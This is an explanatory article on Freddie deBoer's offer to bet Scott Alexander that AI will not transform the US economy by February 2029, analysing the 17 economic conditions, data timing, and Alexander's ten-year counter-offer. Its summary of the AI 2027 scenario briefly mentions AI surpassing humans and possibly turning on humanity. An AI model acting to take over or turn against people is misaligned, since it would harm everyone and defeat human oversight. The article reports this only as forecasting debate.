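# Freddie deBoer's offer to bet Scott Alexander that AI will not transform the economy by 2029

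## Who are deBoer and Alexander, and what did they already disagree about?

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that artificial intelligence would leave the US economy basically normal through February 2029. The two had been arguing about AI since 2024. deBoer, a former academic who publishes on the newsletter platform Substack, expects AI to be a useful technology with real consequences, but thinks ordinary life will go on much as before. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks AI may well bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within a few decades. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which machines overtake humans within about three years.

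Much of the wider debate is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that can match people across most mental work. Definitions vary a good deal, but in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post, Alexander counts an AI as AGI once it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. An AI could meet that definition well before employers give it those jobs, which matters for any bet about the economy.

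### The 2024 exchange

The argument began with deBoer's essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, a response to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warnings about AI. Cosmologists assume, after Copernicus, that human beings do not observe the universe from a privileged spot, and deBoer wanted the same modesty about time. Modern humans have existed for roughly 250,000 years. Allow them another 50,000, and give Harari a long life of 100 years. That life then covers a sliver of the human story, and deBoer thought it a poor assumption that the sliver should happen to contain the most important part. (He put it at 0.33%. The right figure is 0.033%, so the slip weakened his own case.)

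He added that only about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, fewer than many suppose, and that technological and economic growth slowed sharply from about 1970. He also argued that people are inclined to think their own time special because everyone experiences the world from the inside. deBoer allowed that a generation might live at a turning point, but he thought the claim needed extraordinary evidence, and he listed Alexander among the people who make it too easily.

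Alexander's reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, came out in September 2024. It accepts the sum for some events and rejects it for others. Asteroid strikes fall evenly across calendar time, so a century really does have about a 0.03% chance of containing the largest one in human history. Great playwrights fall evenly across people, so a crowded century gets more of them. Inventions, Alexander argued, follow the growth of technology and the economy, and a large part of that growth is recent. His estimates of how much of each quantity falls within deBoer's lifetime vary enormously with the yardstick:

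| What important events are spread evenly across | Share within deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.03% |
| People who have ever lived | 7% |
| Growth in world GDP, in dollars | 66% |
| Growth in world GDP, in proportional terms | 20% |
| Growth in total factor productivity, in absolute terms | 35% |
| Growth in total factor productivity, in proportional terms | 15% |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and capital do not explain, so economists often use it as a rough gauge of technical progress. The proportional versions use logarithms, which give every doubling the same weight whenever it happened. Alexander preferred them because otherwise a modest improvement to a modern tractor would outrank the invention of farming. He settled on a 15% chance that the most exciting single advance so far would fall in deBoer's lifetime.

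To apply this to AI, Alexander borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a "singularity" as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubled the 15% to get a starting probability of about 30% that one would happen in a given lifetime. As a rough check, he noted that the Industrial Revolution happened three or four lifetimes ago.

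The 30% figure is rough, and Alexander himself said he had eyeballed the productivity figures. World GDP tripled over deBoer's life, from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion. That tripling makes up 20% of all proportional growth in history if the world economy started at half a trillion dollars and has grown by a factor of about 240. An earlier starting point, with a smaller economy, makes the share smaller. Still, no reasonable starting point brings it down to 0.03%, and that was Alexander's main point against deBoer.

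Neither man's number is much help in judging three particular years. Alexander's 30%, spread evenly over an 80-year life, gives any three years a little over a 1% chance. Spread over the forty-odd years deBoer had lived by 2024, the period behind the GDP figures, it gives them about 2%. DeBoer's calendar method gives three years out of 300,000, or 0.001%. But these are the odds of a revolution on the scale of farming, and a much smaller change could push unemployment well out of its normal range. A revolution could also begin in 2028 and barely show in the statistics by the following February. Alexander also held that starting probabilities should give way quickly to evidence. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, he wrote, but a person who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should forget that number. The exchange therefore leaves open whether present-day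 AI is that kind of evidence, which is the question that matters for a bet.

deBoer came back with *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*. By Alexander's reasoning, he objected, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. That is true, and Alexander could grant it comfortably: some of those people would have been right. deBoer's better argument was about the slowdown. If growth has already fallen off since 1970, as the economist Robert J. Gordon documents in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, then a smooth exponential climb is a bad description of the past and a shaky guide to the future.

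deBoer illustrated his view with two time travellers. One goes from 1910 to 1960 and finds plumbing, electric light, refrigerators, cars and antibiotics. The other goes from 1960 to 2010 and finds better versions of the same things. By his figures, infant mortality in the United States fell from about 15% to 2.6% in the first half-century and then to 0.6% in the second. The first drop is much larger in absolute terms, at about 12 percentage points against 2, but the proportional declines are much closer, at nearly sixfold and more than fourfold. deBoer was counting what people would notice in daily life, while Alexander was counting rates of improvement, and this difference explains a good part of their disagreement about the past.

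### AI 2027 and Alexander's part in it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, added specific dates to the dispute. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, written by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI agents are clumsy in 2025 and useful by 2026, especially for programming. By late 2026, AI has begun to take some jobs and create others, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington.

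In Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents then speed up AI research itself during 2027, so that each generation helps build the next. AI surpasses human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The United States and China race each other, cut corners on safety, and automate most of the economy by about 2029. The scenario can then end with AI turning on humanity, perhaps as early as 2030, or with a small group of technology executives and officials holding most of the power.

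The group did not present this timeline as its average expectation. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for the takeoff, but by publication his median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, had shifted to 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in an August interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Alexander's own median was later still, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He described the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning he saw about a 20% chance of things moving that quickly. An ordinary American economy in early 2029 would therefore count much more against the scenario's timetable than against Alexander's own forecast.

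Kokotajlo has since moved his dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again. Even on those dates, the automated coder would arrive only about half a year before February 2029.

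The scenario lists Alexander as one of five authors. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the other four (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean) wrote the content, and Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. He also went on a podcast to promote the scenario, and in *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* he listed three posts he had written or co-written for the group's blog. Late in 2025, he wrote in *Open Thread 412* that the group does not employ him, that he does not represent it, that he just rewrites some of its drafts, and that he would stop writing for its blog. He said this was for public relations reasons and that he still agreed with the forecasts, apart from some slight disagreements he had already explained.

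deBoer's offer, in a passage that Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes, calls Alexander an "AI enthusiast" and a "signatory" of the scenario. The second word is loose, since there was nothing to sign. "Enthusiast" is odder, given that the scenario warns that AI might kill everyone.

### "Show me"

deBoer's fullest statement from 2025 is *The Rage of the AI Guy*, and it starts with Alexander. Alexander had written a long post about screening embryos for disease, which deBoer admired as patient, thorough and sceptical in the right places. Near the end, though, Alexander wondered whether anyone would still be growing old and getting type 2 diabetes in 2070. deBoer took this to mean that AI would make medicine obsolete, and he was dismayed that a writer so careful about embryos could toss off a claim that size without evidence. He also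 complained that Alexander had taken "a few weird swipes" at him over the past year because of the Copernican argument.

His case is mostly historical. He argues that people have always expected a great break in history and have nearly always been wrong. His modern example is the Human Genome Project, which serious scientists expected to transform medicine but which he says produced notoriously underwhelming results. On economics, he cites Ha-Joon Chang's argument that the internet changed the economy less than the washing machine did. In a February 2026 interview, according to TBPN Digest's machine-written summary *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he said that the internet and smartphones reshaped society but left productivity growth virtually unchanged.

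A long footnote to the 2025 essay sketches how AI might disappoint while still leaving decent tools for coding, search and summarising. In this scenario, businesses find the systems too error-prone for their core work, cheap open models eat into profits, and lawsuits and regulation slow everything down. Some companies replace workers with bots that do the job worse. DeBoer also claims in the essay that language models cannot reason and that their errors were getting worse as they grew more powerful. Progress since then has made much of that outdated, but his economic argument can stand without it, because even very capable AI may spread slowly.

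Visible change would persuade deBoer. He writes that within a quarter-century of the car becoming a mass product, anyone could see its effects by walking outside, and that a town with electric light looked different when seen from the nearest hill. "Show me. Show me!" he writes, arguing that AI's advocates should be able to point to something similar.

This is a fair demand, but in deBoer's own example the car had twenty-five years to meet it, and ChatGPT had been public for less than three when he wrote. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect an ordinary economy in 2029, but a much weaker reason to expect one in 2045. DeBoer's essays tend to conflate the two predictions, though a bet with a date has to separate them.

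### Why a bet

By offering a bet, deBoer was following a custom of Alexander's own circle. Many of Alexander's readers think people should be willing to bet on what they claim to believe. The sum is often trivial, and the hard part is agreeing on terms exact enough for somebody to lose. The AI Futures Project told critics of its forecasts that "we'd love to find a bet". The economist Bryan Caplan bet $5,000 with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, over whether AI will do anything dramatic to the world economy by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan dismisses his own plain-English account of their disagreement as "vague poetry" and then gives the literal terms.

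Alexander's best-known AI bet shows that even exact terms can cause trouble. In June 2022, image generators could produce the right objects but combined them incorrectly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they would put the lipstick on the astronaut. A commenter called Vitor thought the failure showed a fundamental lack in such systems. Alexander thought a slightly better model would fix it, and they bet $100. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available model five prompts and take ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any dispute.

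Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not generate people, so he had substituted robots. Readers objected, and professional image raters at the data-labelling company Surge gave him one prompt out of five, so he withdrew the claim. In January 2024, Surge scored a newer model at two out of five. That annoyed traders on prediction markets, where the price of a bet can be read as a probability, who had put his chance of winning that year at 62%. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five, Gwern agreed, and Alexander declared victory again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

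Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced results without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the technology, accepted that Alexander had good grounds to claim the bet, but denied that five successful pictures meant AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. Alexander replied that his post had already admitted this, since it showed the same model failing on a harder prompt with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper.

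## What exactly did deBoer offer to bet?

DeBoer hoped to avoid quarrels of that kind by betting on economic statistics. He published *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years* in mid-February 2026. In a passage reproduced by Precariat Musings, he offers to bet $5,000 that AI "will not meaningfully disrupt the economy" over the next three years. They would settle the bet on 14 February 2029.

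DeBoer gave one sum and no odds, so presumably each man was to stake $5,000. At equal stakes, a bettor needs a 50% chance of winning to break even on average, so Alexander would have reason to accept only if he thought deBoer's picture of a normal economy was more likely than not to prove wrong by February 2029. Someone who puts that chance at 20% can worry a great deal about AI and still sensibly turn the offer down. DeBoer would have had to offer that person better than four-to-one odds, for instance his $5,000 against $1,000.

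DeBoer wrote that he used economic terms because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable", while AGI and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition and let people move the goalposts. The economist Arnold Kling quotes the passage at length in *AI and the Economy*. If AI is about to change everything, deBoer argued, the change should show up somewhere in large-scale data, whether as lost jobs, soaring productivity, collapsing pay for knowledge workers or extreme concentrations of wealth. He offered to bet that none of these would go very far, without trying to guess which ones AI would cause, so his list is long and several items have both upper and lower limits.

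### The 17 conditions

A post on the forum LessWrong, *zeshen's shortform*, reproduces the full list, as does *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold. The starting values below are rounded. Those for pay, household income and the Gini coefficient are from 2024, the latest year available when deBoer wrote.

| Group | What must be true on 14 February 2029 | Starting point |
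|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Unemployment is 18% or lower | About 4.4% |
| | At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | About 84% |
| | No BLS occupational category has lost half or more of its jobs | Depends on the category |
| Growth and productivity | Real GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level | Official GDP is quarterly, so February has no figure |
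| | Nonfarm labour productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over three years | 2.7% growth in 2025 |
| Prices and markets | The S&P 500 is no more than 60% below or 225% above its February 2026 level | About 6,850 |
| | Consumer price inflation has averaged between -2% and 18% a year | About 2.4% |
| Companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | No official figure |
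| | The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | No official figure |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35% | About 22 million jobs |
| | Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | No ready-made official total |
| | The median wage in computer and mathematical occupations is down by no more than 60% after inflation | About $106,000 |
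| | Graduates' median earnings are at least 30% above those of people with only a high-school education | About 66% above |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient is below 0.60 | About 0.49 |
| | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | No single official figure; about 20% in a widely used series |
| | The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | About 14% |
| | Median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean | Median about 30% below the mean |

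The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all the income.

The bet's limit for real GDP growth, 35% over three years, works out to about 10.5% a year. The United States has grown that fast only while recovering from the Great Depression and mobilising for the Second World War. The limit for productivity growth, 20%, is about 6.3% a year, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade. The S&P 500 would have to gain about 48% a year to pass its upper limit or lose about 26% a year to pass its lower one. The crash of 2007 to 2009, when the index fell about 57% from peak to trough, would have stayed just within the lower limit.

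Some of the pay and employment limits are even wider. Professional and business services, which includes law, accounting and consulting, could shed more than seven million jobs without deBoer losing the bet. The typical computer worker's pay could fall to about $42,000 in today's money, which is less than the typical American worker earns now. The wording confused at least one Manifold trader, who asked whether deBoer would lose unless wages dropped by 40%. Someone who had read the condition three times replied, correctly, that wages must stay at or above 40% of their present level.

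DeBoer wrote plainly that he would lose the bet if even one of the 17 statements failed. If each had a 96% chance of holding, independently of the others, his chance of winning would be only 50%. They are not independent, because a deep recession would push several measures out of range together, and an uneventful three years would keep nearly all of them within range. His chance of winning is therefore better than the simple multiplication suggests, though still lower than any single limit would imply.

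In an AI boom, productivity would probably be the first of the economy-wide limits to break. Suppose that output grows by an ordinary 2% a year while companies replace workers with machines. If the labour force and the average working week stay the same, productivity passes its 20% limit when unemployment reaches about 16%, so deBoer loses before unemployment reaches its own limit of 18%. The upper limit on GDP hardly matters either, because productivity would probably break its limit first. For GDP to rise 35% while productivity rises only 20%, Americans would have to work 12.5% more hours in total, which is an odd result to expect from a technology that replaces labour. The offer is therefore somewhat riskier for deBoer than the 18% figure alone suggests.

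### Which occupations count?

The condition on occupations is the most likely to start an argument. BLS figures follow the government's Standard Occupational Classification, which sorts work into 23 major groups and then into finer divisions, down to 867 detailed occupations. DeBoer wrote "occupational category", which could mean any of these levels. On Manifold, one trader assumed he meant the major groups. Another replied that the BLS manual uses the word for the narrow ones, but doubted that deBoer had intended this.

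Interpreters and translators show how much the answer matters. They have their own detailed code, 27-3091, and a trader singled them out as already very vulnerable to the AI of early 2026. The occupation has fewer than 100,000 jobs, while its major group, which covers arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, has more than two million. If every translator lost their job, the major group would shrink by less than 5% and deBoer would not lose the bet. On the narrow reading, he would lose once half of the translators' jobs were gone, even though that would barely affect the national economy. Reaching that point would take a decline of about 21% a year.

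The number of occupations matters as well as their size. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs by 2029, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 2% with 23 major groups and 58% with 867 detailed occupations. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but the calculation explains why people who think deBoer is right about the economy still dislike this condition. zeshen sided with deBoer on the other 16 conditions but not this one, because some categories are so small. Kling thought deBoer might have been rash, and imagined him losing because some tiny sub-category went from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Traders were also warier of this condition than of any other in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, which prices the 17 conditions separately.

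The choice of survey could decide the result. The main BLS survey of occupations collects figures from employers and leaves out the self-employed, although many translators work freelance. If freelancers lose work first, that survey will not show it. The monthly household survey includes them, but it samples few people in any small occupation, so its estimates fluctuate from year to year. DeBoer did not specify either survey.

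Changes in how occupations are classified can also make employment in a group appear to rise or fall. A Manifold trader cited as a forecasting error that BLS had expected healthcare support to grow by 23% between 2014 and 2024, when it grew by 88%. But much of that growth came from a 2018 revision that moved personal care aides, a very large occupation, into the group. The group they left shrank, though nobody had lost a job. The government has been preparing another revision for 2028, which falls within the period of the bet. An opponent who read the terms literally could claim the $5,000 because the revision had split an occupation in two.

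DeBoer could have prevented most of this by writing "major group" or by setting a minimum size of, say, a million jobs. The other white-collar conditions have similar but smaller faults. BLS has no occupation called "consultants"; the nearest is "management analysts". Writers are so few compared with developers and accountants that the combined total would hardly change if all writing jobs disappeared, but on the narrow reading of "category", deBoer would lose the bet for that reason alone.

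### Nothing says AI must be the cause

DeBoer introduced the offer as a bet about AI, but none of the 17 conditions mentions it. A war, a pandemic or a financial collapse would count against him just as much as a wave of automation. A repeat of the Great Depression would beat him several times over, with unemployment near 25%, prices falling by much more than 2% a year and shares losing over 80% of their value. (His GDP condition might well survive it, because real output fell by about a quarter.)

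DeBoer could even lose the bet because he was right about AI. If investors decided that AI would never earn back what companies had spent on it, the shares that depend on it would fall, and a bad enough crash could take the S&P 500 below the bet's lower limit. Alexander would then collect $5,000. This is unlikely, since the index would have to fall by 60%, but the terms clearly allow it.

An exception for disasters unrelated to AI would have been fairer to deBoer, but it would have brought back the sort of argument he wanted to avoid. If unemployment reached 19% in a recession during which companies also replaced many of their staff with software, somebody would have to decide how much of the 19% was due to AI, and economists can disagree over questions like that for decades. By leaving causes out, deBoer kept the terms objective but took on the risk of every other kind of catastrophe. He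 therefore had to set wider limits to leave room for ordinary bad luck.

### The figures that will not exist on the day

Nobody will be able to check all 17 conditions on 14 February 2029, because several of the statistics come out long after the period they describe. The labour market figures will be the easiest to check, since BLS normally publishes January's unemployment rate in early February. At least the first estimates of productivity and GDP for the last quarter of 2028 should also be available by then.

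Inequality is a much bigger problem because the data are published late. The Census Bureau publishes its Gini coefficient and household incomes each September for the previous calendar year. On settlement day the latest figures would cover 2027, and those for 2029 would not appear until September 2030. Estimates of the top 1%'s income depend on tax records and usually take about two years or more. The Federal Reserve's wealth figures take around three months, but would still stop in the autumn of 2028. The employer survey of occupations takes place each May and is published the following spring, so its newest figures would probably be from May 2027.

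DeBoer's wording requires each statement to be true on the settlement date, and he also wanted to pay out that day, but the slower statistics won't have been published by then. Using the latest published figures would favour him, because they would not yet show a surge in inequality during 2028. Waiting for figures that cover the settlement date would delay a $5,000 payment until late 2030 or later. The list also doesn't specify which estimate to use for the top 1%, and the published estimates differ by several percentage points. This probably won't matter with the limit at 35%, but two people who meant to go through with the bet would want to agree on a source in writing first.

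A figure might never appear. BLS published no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped the survey.

The last condition is ambiguous, which better timing would not fix. It says that median household income must not have "fallen by more than 40%" relative to the mean. This naturally means that the ratio of median to mean, now about 0.7, must not drop below about 0.42. A careless reader could take it to mean that the median must not be more than 40% below the mean, which would be a much closer limit because the median is already about 30% below.

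### Are the limits too wide?

The most common complaint about the offer was that deBoer had made it too easy for himself to win. An automated account on Manifold, which another trader identified as running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, called the conditions "absurdly wide" and said he would still win with unemployment at 17%. That would put more than 20 million more Americans out of work. Precariat Musings argued that deBoer's definition of "normal" was too broad. If the professional sector shrank by over a third and unemployment passed 18% within three years, the newsletter said, AI would probably have become as capable as most elite white-collar workers, so deBoer's threshold for an abnormal economy was close to requiring AGI.

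One trader on Manifold refused to bet on terms like these because either man could win in a world that better fit the other's view. The trader argued that growth just short of deBoer's limits would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI, yet deBoer would win. Alexander, meanwhile, could win on the occupational condition alone, without any large disruption, in a world much closer to what deBoer expects. "Unprecedented" is a slight overstatement, given the 1930s and 1940s, but the criticism is a good one. The conditions allow very large changes in the economy as a whole but, on one reading, very little change in a single small trade, and these faults don't offset each other.

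DeBoer answered the complaint in a comment under Kling's post. He said he had thought the whole point was that AI would soon put a great many people out of work, so an 18% limit on unemployment should not look outlandish to anyone who believed that. He added that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it difficult to choose limits that a non-AI catastrophe would not break. He was referring to the pandemic, when the rate peaked at almost 15% in April 2020. TBPN Digest wrongly places the 15% in the 2008 financial crisis, after which unemployment peaked at 10%.

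The pandemic is a good reason not to set the unemployment limit at 10% or 12%, because the bet has no exception for unrelated disasters. It is a weaker reason to go as high as 18%, since unemployment in 2020 fell back below 10% within a few months and deBoer's condition concerns the rate on one particular day. The effect of a 2027 pandemic on unemployment might well be over by February 2029. He could have chosen 15% at little extra risk, and people would have found the offer harder to dismiss.

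Whether his point about AI's promoters holds depends on the promoter. In the same week as the offer, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. If that happened and employers acted on it quickly, the economy could breach several of deBoer's limits well before 2029, so Suleyman would have little excuse for refusing the bet. The point is less clear for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to TBPN Digest, he claimed that half of all jobs would vanish within a couple of years. His best-known forecast, from May 2025, was narrower. He said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Most of that range lies below deBoer's 18% limit, so Amodei could be right about unemployment and deBoer could still win.

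## How did Alexander respond, and was a bet agreed?

Alexander turned down the three-year terms and proposed ten years instead. Neither man appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026.

Alexander replied that his median for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that economic effects as large as deBoer described might take a few years more. He ended, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." Precariat Musings quotes this reply without saying where he posted it.

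The newsletter describes this as accepting the wager with a longer timeframe. But the deadline was central to deBoer's proposal, so changing it amounts to a counter-offer, which deBoer would have had to accept. On 18 February deBoer discussed the bet on TBPN, a technology talk show. According to TBPN Digest, Alexander had "balked" and countered with ten years, which fits the 2036 date. The Digest's summary is a little unclear about the outcome, since it first says that deBoer "made a wager" with Alexander and ends by calling the bet "unsettled". The play-money market on Manifold doesn't depend on whether the two agreed, because it asks traders to suppose that they had accepted the original conditions.

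### What would "the same bet" mean in 2036?

DeBoer chose his limits for a three-year period, and several of them make little sense over ten. With real GDP growth capped at 35% over a decade, he would lose if growth averaged about 3.1% a year, which the United States exceeded in the 1990s. The S&P 500 would break its upper limit by gaining 12.5% a year, and it did better than that in the ten years before the offer, when it rose by more than 250%. A 20% cap on productivity growth would allow only 1.8% a year, well below the 2.7% recorded for 2025. DeBoer could therefore lose $5,000 in an ordinary good decade, even if AI did nothing remarkable. The condition on occupations would also become much harder to meet, because small trades sometimes lose half their jobs in ten years, as typists already have.

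DeBoer and Alexander could instead have kept the same annual pace and compounded the limits. DeBoer would then win even if real GDP grew by about 170% and the S&P 500 rose fiftyfold. Hardly anyone who expects AI to transform the economy would bet against him on those terms.

They would have needed new limits between these extremes, and the choice would have decided which of them had the better side of the bet. In his reply as quoted, Alexander showed he was willing to negotiate by saying "I'm game", but he didn't mention limits or odds, so they still had most of the terms to negotiate.

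### The motte and the bailey

DeBoer was unimpressed. By TBPN Digest's account, he saw the counter-proposal as a classic "motte and bailey". The name comes from a type of medieval castle with a pleasant but poorly defended courtyard, the bailey, and a fortified mound, the motte, to which people could retreat under attack. In an argument, someone makes a dramatic claim, falls back on a safer one when challenged, and returns to the dramatic one once the challenger has gone away. (Alexander did a great deal to popularise the phrase on his previous blog, so he would have recognised the accusation.)

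Here the dramatic claim is that AI will soon put enormous numbers of people out of work, and the safer one is that it will do so sometime in the next decade or two. "If you really believe these things, 18% unemployment is not an extravagant figure," deBoer said. The inconsistency bothered him more than the prediction did. He said he was never sure how seriously "these AI people" took their own forecasts, and he noted that company executives have a financial motive to exaggerate.

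He also recalled a prediction from 1998, when a distinguished geneticist told him and his classmates at high school that doctors would be obsolete in a decade because of the Human Genome Project. The story suits his purposes because the geneticist gave a date, so anyone could check in 2008 and find that there were still doctors. This kind of check is impossible when a forecaster keeps moving the date.

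Still, the accusation applies to Alexander only if he had made the dramatic claim himself. The best guide to his beliefs is his essay *My AI Opinions*, which he wrote to give to people who asked about them. It came out in June 2026, four months after the offer, so it isn't proof of what he thought in February, but he says in it that he had not changed his mind since *AI 2027*.

### Alexander's odds for February 2029

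In his post, Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time between AGI's arrival and when AI is actually doing half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and thinks there is a 25% chance that it will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

Alexander's reasons for expecting a long gap support deBoer's position. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, so he halves the figure to about 10 years. Regulation could slow things down a great deal, though he notes that it delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years. AI could also spread faster because it may be easier to adopt. A company that adopts computers has to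 hire an IT department and buy specialist software, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could install itself and train the staff.

For AI to be doing half of knowledge work by 14 February 2029, AGI must arrive before then and the gap must be short. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, linear interpolation to the 2034 figure gives about a 29% chance of AGI by the deadline. The gap would also have to be under three years, because AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote. If these two conditions are independent, the chance of both is 29% × 25%, or about 7%.

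Even this figure is too high, because a gap of two years and eleven months would count as "under three years" but miss the deadline if AGI arrived at the end of 2027. If we spread the probabilities evenly within each of Alexander's ranges and count only the combinations that finish in time, the figure falls to about 4%. The same method gives about 19% for February 2036.

| On Alexander's June 2026 figures | By February 2029 | By February 2036 |
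|---|---|---|
| AGI has arrived | 29% | 53% |
| AI does half of knowledge work, if AGI's date and the gap are independent | 4% | 19% |
| The most this could be if they are linked | 25% | About 50% |
| Chance of winning needed to break even at equal stakes | 50% | 50% |

The two probably aren't independent. If AI becomes very good at improving itself, AGI could come early and then manage its own introduction into the workplace, which would make a short gap more likely when AGI comes early. But this can only help so much, because half of knowledge work can't be automated by February 2029 unless the gap is under three years, and Alexander gives that only a 25% chance overall. His odds assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. He puts the chance of a well-designed pause between the United States and China at about 40% at some point before humans lose the ability to stop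 a hostile AI, so his overall forecast should be somewhat slower than these figures suggest.

None of this gives deBoer's exact chance of losing, because the 17 conditions measure other things and could fail well before AI does half of knowledge work. If knowledge workers make up 40% of the labour force, and AI took slightly more than a third of their jobs, unemployment would rise from 4.4% to above 18% if none of them found other work. If they all found other work, productivity might well exceed its limit instead. DeBoer could also lose because of a financial crash or the decline of one small occupation. Alexander's chance of winning on the February terms was therefore higher than 4%, and perhaps higher than 7%, but it would have had to be far higher to justify equal stakes.

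By his own estimates, Alexander was right to refuse the bet, and refusing was consistent with thinking that AI will transform the world. His median estimate is that AI will take four years to go from AGI to clearly outdoing the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten, but that AGI will take ten years to take over half of office work. In most of the futures he describes, superhuman AI therefore exists before AGI does half of office work. He could infer fairly little about AI's capabilities from an economy that looked normal in 2029.

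### Was 2036 a good bet for him?

By the same arithmetic, Alexander's counter-proposal gives him a 19% chance of winning, which is much better than 4% but still short of the 50% he would need at equal stakes. Even if early AGI always coincided with fast adoption, his figures would give him only just 50%. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP goes "vertical" around then or in the early 2040s. February 2036 is a little too early for most of this.

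Alexander's February reply sounded more hopeful than his June post. In February he put AGI in the early 2030s and added "a few years", which comes to roughly 2036 and would make the bet about even. By June his median for AGI was 2034 and his median gap was ten years. Medians can't simply be added, but the June forecast is clearly slower. The difference may be partly because AI doing half of all knowledge work is a higher bar than the changes deBoer had listed, and partly because a quick reply gets less thought than a long post full of probabilities.

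Whether Alexander should want the 2036 version therefore depends on its limits. If deBoer's three-year limits carried over unchanged, Alexander could easily be the favourite, because normal growth might be enough for him to win. If only an AI boom could break the limits, he would need favourable odds.

Kling, an economist who had no part in *AI 2027*, would probably be more willing than Alexander to take the 2036 side. He thinks deBoer is more likely than not to win over three years, but expects "many or all" of the benchmarks to fall over six or eight. His forecast is considerably faster than Alexander's.

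Other people did agree on odds that summer. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records terms agreed on X on 15 and 16 August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At four to one, that side needs a 20% chance of winning to break even on average.

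The August terms are also much simpler than deBoer's. They rely on one statistic, so job losses among translators could not decide the bet. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count as an AI boom.

Alexander could also have kept the 2029 deadline and asked deBoer for odds. Someone who gave himself a 7% chance of winning could fairly stake about $375 against deBoer's $5,000. The bet would have been small, but it would have been settled in three years. By moving the date instead, Alexander left himself open to the charge of putting off the test, though he had good reason to think 2029 was too early.

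### Had Alexander endorsed the faster forecast?

DeBoer had some reason to expect Alexander to take the bet. Alexander's name is on a scenario in which AI automates most of the economy by about 2029. If events had followed it, several of the bet's 17 conditions would have failed. When the scenario came out, he and Kokotajlo presented it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Alexander said that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were predicting AGI in three years and superintelligence in five, and that people thought this was crazy. The scenario was partly meant to show concretely how it might happen.

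Alexander had explained how the scenario could happen, but he had publicly given its pace only a 20% chance. He quotes that line in *My AI Opinions* as evidence that his view is not new. At those odds, he would have had the same reason to turn deBoer down in April 2025. He published the claim ten months before the challenge, so he can't have retreated to it in response.

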